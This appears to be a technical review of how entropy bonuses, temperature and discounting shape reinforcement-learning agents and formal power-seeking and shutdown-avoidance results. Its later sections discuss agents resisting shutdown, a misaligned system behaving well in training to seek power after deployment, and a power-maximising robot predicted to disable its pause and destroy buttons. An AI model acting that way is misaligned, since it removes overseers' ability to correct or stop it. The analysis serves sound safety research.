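*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) compared an entropy-driven agent with other agents without matching their lifetimes in advance. Food appeared and disappeared at random in two opposite corners of a 5 × 5 grid, and the agent had to visit a corner to find out whether it had food. It could store up to 30 units of energy and gained 15 from each meal. All the main comparisons used a discount factor of γ = 0.99, except for the empowerment agent, which looked five steps ahead.

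The entropy-driven agent visited both corners in 94% of runs and travelled between them 13.3 times per thousand steps. It acted more randomly when its store was more than half full and headed for food when the store was lower.

The main comparison agent used active inference, a theory in which agents seek states they prefer and observations that reduce their uncertainty. It chose each action by a softmax over expected costs. Like Baker and colleagues' softmax, it accounted for the randomness of its own later actions but received no bonus for that randomness.

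Mylonas and Moreno-Bote varied the active-inference agent's temperature from 2 to 0.1 (they report it as an inverse temperature from 0.5 to 10). Its average lifetime rose from 539 steps at the highest temperature to 4,883 at the lowest. At the highest temperatures it typically covered 22 or 23 of the 25 cells, but at the lowest it stayed around one food source and covered about six. At a temperature of 1.25 it lived about as long as the entropy-driven agent, and at every lower temperature it lived longer. The entropy-driven agent could therefore have lived much longer than it did. But at 1.25 the active-inference agent moved between the corners only 3.8 times per thousand steps, so the entropy bonus produced much more exploration for a similar lifetime.

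These lifetimes depend partly on the penalty for death, which Mylonas and Moreno-Bote had to choose for the active-inference agent. With a penalty of 0, the agent rated being nearly dead above being well fed, except at the lowest temperatures. With a penalty of 1,382, the value implied by its other settings, it lived much longer but hardly explored. They used 100 because the agent then both survived and explored.

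The modeller of an entropy-driven agent makes a similar choice when deciding which states are absorbing. In *Controlled maximal variability along with reliable performance in recurrent neural networks*, Mastrogiuseppe and Moreno-Bote use an agent that sends currents into a simulated network of 100 neurons, and they define death, the absorbing state, as whatever activity they want the agent to avoid. When they defined it as too much total activity, the agent learned to keep the activity below the limit while still varying it widely. In another experiment, the agent died if the activity of two chosen neurons left a certain region, and their activity traced out the region's shape.

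The agents in all these experiments therefore worked out for themselves how to survive, but the modeller built the reason for surviving into the worlds by leaving the dead state with only one action.

### Automatic temperature tuning

Practical agents usually receive both rewards and an entropy bonus, and their temperature often changes during training. In the version of soft actor-critic that Yu and colleagues studied, the designer sets a target entropy and the algorithm adjusts α to meet it. It repeatedly changes α to reduce

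α × (average entropy of the policy − target entropy).

If the agent is more random than the target, the bracket is positive and the algorithm lowers α, which makes the agent less random. It raises α in the opposite case. Training usually starts with a high α, often 1, which falls as the agent learns.

With continuous actions, the target entropy is often negative. For a walking robot, Yu and colleagues set it to about −1.61 per joint, which is the entropy of a uniform choice from a tenth of the joint's range. A uniform choice from the whole range has an entropy of 0.69. During training, the average entropy per joint falls from near 0.69 towards −1.61, so the bonus for each extra step becomes a penalty. The bonus therefore favours longer episodes early in training and shorter ones later, although α is usually small by then.

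Tuning also makes the temperature depend on the discount factor. Suppose an agent chooses once between a room that pays 1 per step forever and a room that pays 0, and the target entropy corresponds to picking the better room 90% of the time. The agent does this when

γ/(α(1 − γ)) = ln 9,

so the algorithm settles on an α of 4.1 at γ = 0.9 and 45 at γ = 0.99. An experiment that raised only γ would in fact raise both, and could not separate the effect of patience from that of temperature.

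### Removing the entropy reward

Soft actor-critic uses entropy in two places. Its policy update favours randomness in the present choice, and its estimate of an action's value includes the entropy the agent will collect later. Yu and colleagues tested SACLite, a version that keeps the first use and drops the second. At a fixed α, the target policy in SACLite is a softmax over action values that account for the agent's later randomness but include no bonus for it. Comparing SACLite with the full algorithm therefore isolates the part of the entropy bonus that gives an agent a reason to keep future choices available.

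A third version, SACZero, keeps the later bonus but subtracts its running average, so extra steps no longer earn a bonus on average. Yu and colleagues compared the three on 26 simulated tasks, mostly with α tuned from a starting value of 1 and with nine training runs per curve.

| Tasks | Can an episode end early? | Full algorithm compared with SACLite |
|---|---|---|
| Four robot-arm tasks | No | Much worse at pushing and at picking and placing |
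| Two-legged walking (two tasks), moon landing and car racing | Yes | Clearly worse at both walking tasks |
| Four running robots | In three of the four | Almost the same |
| Eight other control tasks | No | Much worse on three, almost the same on five |
| Six navigation tasks with a safety limit | No | Slower on four; on the two pushing tasks, less successful and over the safety limit |

The later bonus changed how long some agents stayed alive, as in the five-position chain and the two-legged walker's splits. SACLite learned to finish the chain and quickly abandoned the splits. But the bonus made little difference for the three running robots whose episodes ended if they fell. A robot that falls can't keep earning rewards for running, so the task already gave these robots a good reason to stay up.

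Longer survival can't explain the poor results on the robot-arm tasks, because their episodes always lasted 50 steps. Yu and colleagues suggest two other causes. The bonus keeps changing as the algorithm adjusts α, which makes values harder to learn, and it can distract the agent from the task. SACZero did about as well as SACLite at pushing, which suggests that the changing bonus was the problem there. It did worse than SACLite at sliding and at picking and placing, which suggests that the bonus was also a distraction in those tasks.

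Yu and colleagues tested whether the entropy bonus makes agents more robust to changes in their surroundings, as many researchers expect. They trained agents to cross a small field and then added a wall. Over 500 attempts, the full algorithm averaged 9.46 and SACLite 9.68, so in this test the later bonus gave no advantage in finding another way through.

These comparisons held γ fixed within each task, usually at 0.99 or 0.98, so they don't show whether the bonus would have affected a more patient agent more or less. Most of the results are also learning curves, which show clear differences on some tasks but don't give a single effect size.

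### Tasks that need precise actions

Zhang and colleagues also compared soft actor-critic with PPO, which again had no entropy objective, on six control tasks. Soft actor-critic did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle, flying a four-rotor drone and controlling a four-legged robot. It did better at balancing a two-part arm, going round a wall to reach a goal, and hopping. Soft actor-critic learned to fly the drone in a simplified simulation but always failed in a more realistic one, while PPO succeeded.

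The two algorithms differ in more than their use of entropy, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the bonus caused the failures. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained two estimates of action values on the same data, one that included entropy from later steps and one that didn't. At one moment when the vehicle was about to leave its path, the estimate without entropy was high only for a small range of actions that would bring the vehicle back. The estimate with entropy favoured steering further off the path, because the agent could act more randomly there.

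This is the same conflict as in their small example with a good and a bad state. In the hopping task, a similar distortion helped. It made the robot lean forward when the estimate without entropy favoured a safer posture, and this risky movement eventually led to higher rewards.

Zhang and colleagues then changed soft actor-critic so that it ignored later entropy wherever the two estimates disagreed strongly. The new version steered the vehicle back onto its path and kept the drone close to its route, which is stronger evidence that the entropy bonus had caused the original failures. They don't propose it as a practical algorithm, because comparing the two estimates for every possible action is unrealistic when there are many actions. Ordinary automatic tuning can't make the same correction, because it sets a single α for all states and the vehicle needs precise actions in only some states.

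## How far do these results apply to trained systems?

The theorems describe how optimal and softmax agents behave given a reward function. Developers use a reward signal to train a network, but they can't infer from that signal alone how the network will behave in new situations. Turner and colleagues left the step from optimal policies to learned ones for future work.

### The case for carrying the results over

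Turner and Tadepalli treat the whole training process as a choice rule that takes a reward function and outputs a probability for each way the trained network might behave. Retargetability is then a property of the training process, and power-seeking is a property of the network it produces. They argue that good training methods tend to be retargetable, because developers want a method that can teach a robot to clean a room or, with a different reward, to do something else.

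The main example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player avoids traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The analysis starts with the first move, when the player has five actions. A simple learning algorithm tries actions for a while, sometimes at random, and then settles on the one with the highest estimated reward. Take any one action, such as climbing down the ladder. In every orbit, at least four times as many reward functions make the algorithm favour one of the other four actions as make it favour that one. This holds even if the algorithm never tries the best action.

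They then ask whether an agent will leave the first room. Suppose it can bring about whichever screen has the highest reward after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible outside the room than inside it, because the rooms, scores and inventories vary, so most reward functions lead the agent out. But finding the best screen would take an exhaustive search, so Turner and Tadepalli also consider practical algorithms that earn a fixed reward for each item held at the end:

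- DQN, an algorithm from 2015, isn't good enough at exploring to learn to leave the first room. No reward for items elsewhere can change what it learns, so it is not retargetable.
- An algorithm that can explore three more rooms will find a sword. If it stays in the first room with the key, the key must be worth more than the sword, and swapping their rewards sends it out.
- Go-Explore, an algorithm from 2021, is much better at exploring, so Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be more retargetable still.

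This last part is an informal argument, and the swap matters less than it seems to. Turner and Tadepalli assume that items have positive rewards and that the agent can finish with both the sword and a key. Having both is therefore always worth more than having only a key, so an agent that reliably found the best inventory would leave regardless of the items' exact rewards.

The comparison shows how randomness during training can matter, since a reward affects the network only if the agent comes across it. An entropy bonus that improves exploration could therefore make training more retargetable, even if the finished agent acts at a low temperature.

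### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, assume that a trained agent has learned a goal, which they represent as a reward function. Their "training-compatible goal set" contains every reward function that makes the agent's behaviour during training optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the far end of the training levels, so the set includes both a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

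Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new state where one action shuts it down. From there, the agent can't return to any state it saw in training, so training doesn't limit the rewards of the states ahead. Shuffling those rewards in any way gives another goal compatible with training.

In their model, the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but it can collect the reward of a "recurrent" state again and again. If the agent's discounted visits to a recurrent state add up to more than 1, shutdown can be optimal only if its reward is higher than that state's, and swapping the two rewards makes the agent avoid shutdown. With n such states, the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals, ignoring ties, which is 90% for nine states.

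More states qualify as γ rises. If the agent first reaches a state after k steps and can then stay there, the state's discounted visits add up to γ^(k−1)/(1 − γ). For a state one step away, this total is above 1 at any γ above 0. A state 10 steps away qualifies when γ is above about 0.82, and one 100 steps away when γ is above about 0.97.

The result depends on how the model treats shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar assume that no reward is negative. If every state had a reward of −1, the agent would receive −1 once if it shut down and at every step if it carried on, so it would shut down. And if shutdown gave a reward at every step, as A does in the fork, the swap could fail for any state more than one step away.

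The proof covers agents that act optimally for the goal they learned, but the same argument works for an action softmax at every temperature. If shutdown is more likely than all the other actions combined, it must be the best action. The swap makes some other action better than shutdown, and therefore more likely. The argument also works for an entropy bonus when the number of actions is finite, because the bonus can only add to the value of continuing. It doesn't work for a KL penalty. If the reference policy shuts down 99% of the time in the new state, a KL-regularised agent with a high enough temperature will shut down nearly as often, whatever its goal.

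### Does counting goals predict what training produces?

Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. Critics of counting arguments dispute this assumption. Thorstad gives the example of a choice between helping an old lady cross the street and robbing her. He values these outcomes at 1 and −100, and doubts that he could easily have ended up with the values swapped. Adding blackmail and murder to the list greatly increases the number of ways to shuffle the values among the outcomes so that they favour crime, but it hardly makes him more likely to commit a crime. He argues that the same is true of a capable AI system with reasonably good training.

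Krakovna and Kramar's model partly avoids this objection, because it shuffles only the rewards of states that the agent never saw in training. However, training also affects what a network does in unfamiliar situations. Nearly all functions that fit a set of training examples give wrong answers elsewhere, yet trained networks often get new examples right. Even the CoinRun agent, which learned the wrong goal, learned a simple one that carried over predictably to new levels, rather than behaving as though it had random rewards for unfamiliar screens.

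*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) defends the prediction of power-seeking without relying on a uniform count of reward functions. It argues that a capable system with misaligned goals would behave well in training because it expected supervisors to penalise anything else. Its good behaviour would earn high reward, which would reinforce those goals, and it would seek power more directly after deployment. This argument depends on how training shapes goals, so evidence about training could support or undermine it, but a count of reward functions could not.

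The objection to counting goals is weaker for an outcome-softmax agent at a very high temperature, because its goals barely affect its choices. That agent continues in the fork because more of the outcomes on its list require continuing. Critics can instead object to the list, which depends on how the modeller divides up outcomes.

The objection applies even less to a maximum-entropy agent. With no rewards and no discounting, the agent continues in the fork two thirds of the time, and calculating this figure doesn't require a distribution over goals. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' robots learned to stay upright and walk around with every reward set to zero. The preference for options can therefore come from the entropy bonus itself, at least in the environment where the agent trained.

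### Reward as a training signal

Turner has raised a different objection to his own theorems. His essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that a network trained with rewards doesn't necessarily learn to seek reward. In a policy-gradient method, the algorithm samples an action, then adjusts the network to make that action more or less likely. The reward that follows the action determines the direction and size of the adjustment. This procedure doesn't require the network to represent reward or pursue it.

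The essay defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that would reliably choose, for example, getting reward without eating pizza over eating pizza without getting reward. A later note limits the essay's claims to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which do not plan with an explicit model of the world. The argument may therefore not apply to agents that plan this way.

In May 2023, Turner added a warning to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his earlier introduction to the theorems. He still thought its technical claims were correct but called the post "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gave an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do. He added that his later work with Tadepalli treats reward functions more realistically.

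Turner and Tadepalli's theorem requires only that changing the training rewards changes the trained agent's behaviour in the right way, so it can apply even if the reward doesn't become the agent's goal. They compare this to altering a person's reward circuitry, which would presumably change that person's priorities. They call the step from this analogy to real-world agents speculative.

Turner's objection also applies to the entropy bonus, because the bonus is another training signal. A network may learn habits that earned the bonus in training without acquiring a general preference for open options. The bonus also normally stops when training does. Predicting that a trained network will keep its options open in a new environment therefore requires an assumption about how it generalises, though it doesn't require counting goals.

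How well the results apply also depends on the type of training. In *Many arguments for AI x risk are wrong* (2024), Turner called it implausible that developers would produce a scheming AI just by scaling up networks and adding a little reinforcement learning from human feedback. A commenter asked about instead training a system for a very long time on tasks scored by their outcomes, until it pursues specific outcomes in many circumstances. Turner and Tadepalli's argument fits this method better, because the developers deliberately make the final outcome depend on the reward.

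### How much power would an agent seek?

Thorstad argues that even a sound result about avoiding shutdown would not support the strongest claims about catastrophe. Those claims require many intelligent agents to pursue some aim to an extent that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. An agent might resist being switched off without wanting to go that far. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

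Thorstad accepts that training can produce unintended goals. For example, one agent trained to open chests with keys began collecting keys for their own sake. He doubts that such failures would become catastrophic in systems that understand human values, and reports that GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. But this is weak evidence, since a model's answer to a hypothetical question may differ from what it does when pursuing a goal.

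Thorstad's "Dreamland" example replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Thorstad suggests that if agents really would enter Dreamland, developers have an easy way to make them safe. But if a sophisticated agent would treat all the sheep as much the same, he suggests, counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

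A maximum-entropy agent would prefer Dreamland because its entropy bonus counts actions even when their results are trivial. Suppose Dreamland offers 1,000 moves at every step and no reward, while the outside world offers ten actions and a reward of at most 1 per step. Dreamland is worth more whenever α ln 1,000 > 1 + α ln 10, or at temperatures α above about 0.22. With a KL penalty and a uniform reference policy instead, the extra moves have no value.

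In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney defends a limited version of the claim that agents seek power. He considers agents that maximise expected utility and whose utilities are equally likely to be arranged in any order. If one option lets such an agent bring about everything another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first option also extends what the agent can do in every direction, the agent is virtually certain to choose it and would accept at least a small risk to get it.

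Most real choices involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what all such agents tend to do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, with the rest equally likely. An agent that assigns utility 1 to nine outcomes and 0 to the tenth gets an expected utility of 1 from the first option and 0.92 from the second, so it prefers the first. An agent that assigns 1 to a single outcome and 0 to the rest gets 0.11 and 0.25, so it prefers the second.

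An entropy bonus with no rewards gives a complete ranking, and it ranks these two options equally because each offers ten actions. Once the agent also has rewards, Tarsney's problem returns, and predicting the agent's choice requires some knowledge of what it values.

Tarsney makes an exception for near-absolute power because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is valuable for almost any goal. He expects the idea of convergent power-seeking to be less predictive in a world where many agents limit each other and seeking power is risky. He also thinks the argument can be worrying without precise probabilities, because even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be serious.

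### Which rule does language-model training resemble?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is an action, and the text so far is the state. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train the model to earn high scores from a reward model, commonly subtracting a penalty for diverging from an earlier version of the model. Of the four rules, the KL-regularised policy is closest to this setup, with the earlier version as the reference. The reward model also involves a softmax, but that softmax describes how people choose between responses.

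Discounting usually matters little here. The score typically arrives at the end of the response and developers often set γ to 1, so the length of the response or task limits the horizon. Some developers drop the KL penalty when they train models on problems with checkable answers, so the objective no longer explicitly keeps the model close to the reference policy.

Standard PPO can include an entropy bonus, but it normally rewards only the entropy of the current choice and does not add entropy from later choices to the return. SACLite, a version of soft actor-critic, also leaves later entropy out of the return. A full maximum-entropy objective would include it, and so would reward a language model for delaying the token that ends its response, because the model earns no entropy bonus after that token.

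Users and developers can change a separate sampling temperature, T, after training. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Changing T leaves the network unchanged and does not make the model plan for its own later randomness.

The two temperatures can have opposite effects. Suppose a model must choose between two one-token replies, one that accepts shutdown and one that resists it. The reference model resists 1% of the time, and the reward model mistakenly scores resisting 2 points higher. The KL-regularised policy multiplies the reference odds by exp(2/α), and sampling then raises the resulting odds to the power 1/T:

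| Training temperature α | Sampling temperature T | Probability of resisting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 35.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 6.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 2.7% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 2 | 21.5% |
| 1 | 100 | 49.4% |

In this example, raising the training temperature α makes resistance rarer because it moves the trained model back toward the reference model. Raising the sampling temperature T brings the probabilities of the two replies closer to equal. This makes resistance more common here because the trained model resists less than half the time, but it would make resistance less common if the model resisted more than half the time.

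These results are calculations for an ideal policy. Turner and Tadepalli's most complex example is an Atari game, and Krakovna and Kramar report no experiments, so neither paper measures how α, γ or T affects a language model's tendency to resist shutdown.

### Temperature and discounting as safety settings

Raising α has very different effects under an entropy bonus and a KL penalty. In the earlier example, an agent chose between a room with a reward of 1 per step and a room with four actions and no reward. At γ = 0.9, raising α from 0.5 to 10 made a maximum-entropy agent switch from the reward room to the four-action room. With a KL penalty and a uniform reference policy, the same change raises the probability of choosing the four-action room only from almost zero to 29%. If the reference policy chooses the reward room 99% of the time, the probability at α = 10 is only 0.4%.

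A strong KL penalty is therefore only as safe as its reference policy. It also suppresses good changes as well as bad ones. If the reply that scored 2 points higher in the table had been a rare but correct answer, raising α from 1 to 2 would still have cut its probability from 6.9% to 2.7%.

Raising the sampling temperature can make an agent fail at long tasks well before it removes a strong tendency, such as resisting shutdown. Suppose a task requires 20 correct choices in a row and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time. It completes the task 82% of the time. If each choice has one wrong alternative, doubling T lowers its accuracy per choice to 91% and its success rate to 15%. If the agent also resisted shutdown 99% of the time, the same change would lower that rate only to 91%.

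A low discount factor has a similar drawback. In Krakovna and Kramar's model, keeping γ below about 0.97 stops states 100 steps away from counting towards the guarantee that most goals avoid shutdown, though states one step away still count at any γ above 0. But a reward for finishing a 100-step task would then keep less than 5% of its weight, so the agent would often abandon the task for a smaller, earlier reward. Developers could reward intermediate steps to keep the agent working, but this could also restore the incentives that the low discount factor was meant to remove.

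### Softly maximising human power

Limited optimisation can also be part of a safety design. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes a robot that tries to increase people's power without guessing their actual goals. For each person, the robot considers many possible goals and estimates the probability that the person could achieve each one. It squares these probabilities, adds them up and takes the base-2 logarithm. A choice between two certain outcomes counts as one bit of power. A choice between two coin tosses, each leading to a different pair of outcomes, counts as zero because the person can't rely on getting any of the four.

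The robot then combines everyone's power in a way that penalises inequality. No gain to someone who already has at least one bit can make up for reducing another person from one bit to zero.

Heitzig and Potham keep the robot from fully maximising this measure because they want it to explore, and because they worry that the measure may miss something important that full maximisation would push to an extreme. All of the robot's action values Q are negative, and it chooses each action with probability proportional to (−Q)^(−β), where a higher β means less randomness. At β = 5, an action whose value is half as far below zero as another's is 32 times as likely to be chosen. Only the ratios between values matter, so if a longer horizon scales them all up by the same factor, the robot's choices stay just as random, whereas an ordinary softmax would become less random.

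Heitzig and Potham's robot also models people as softmax agents. If a person has a temperature of 1/3, the robot's ideal menu has about 19 options, because adding more would cause too many mistakes. At a temperature of 1, the ideal menu has about two. A robot that maximised empowerment in Klyubin and colleagues' sense would instead offer as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham's robot asks for confirmation more often when it or the person is more patient, meaning that either has a higher discount factor.

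Heitzig and Potham tested the design in a small gridworld where a locked door blocked a simulated person's way. They used a discount factor of 0.99 and raised β from 1 to 5 during training. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and move aside, although it didn't know where the person wanted to go.

Their analysis also predicts less desirable behaviour. The robot may gain power for itself while helping people, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand. If it has a pause button and a destroy button, it will usually disable the destroy button, because a destroyed robot can't help anyone. If it estimates that it is very helpful, it may disable the pause button as well. Soft maximisation offers little protection when the robot expects a large advantage from disabling a button. If the robot could only disable the pause button or leave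 it alone, and disabling it brought the value halfway to zero, the robot would disable it 97% of the time at β = 5.
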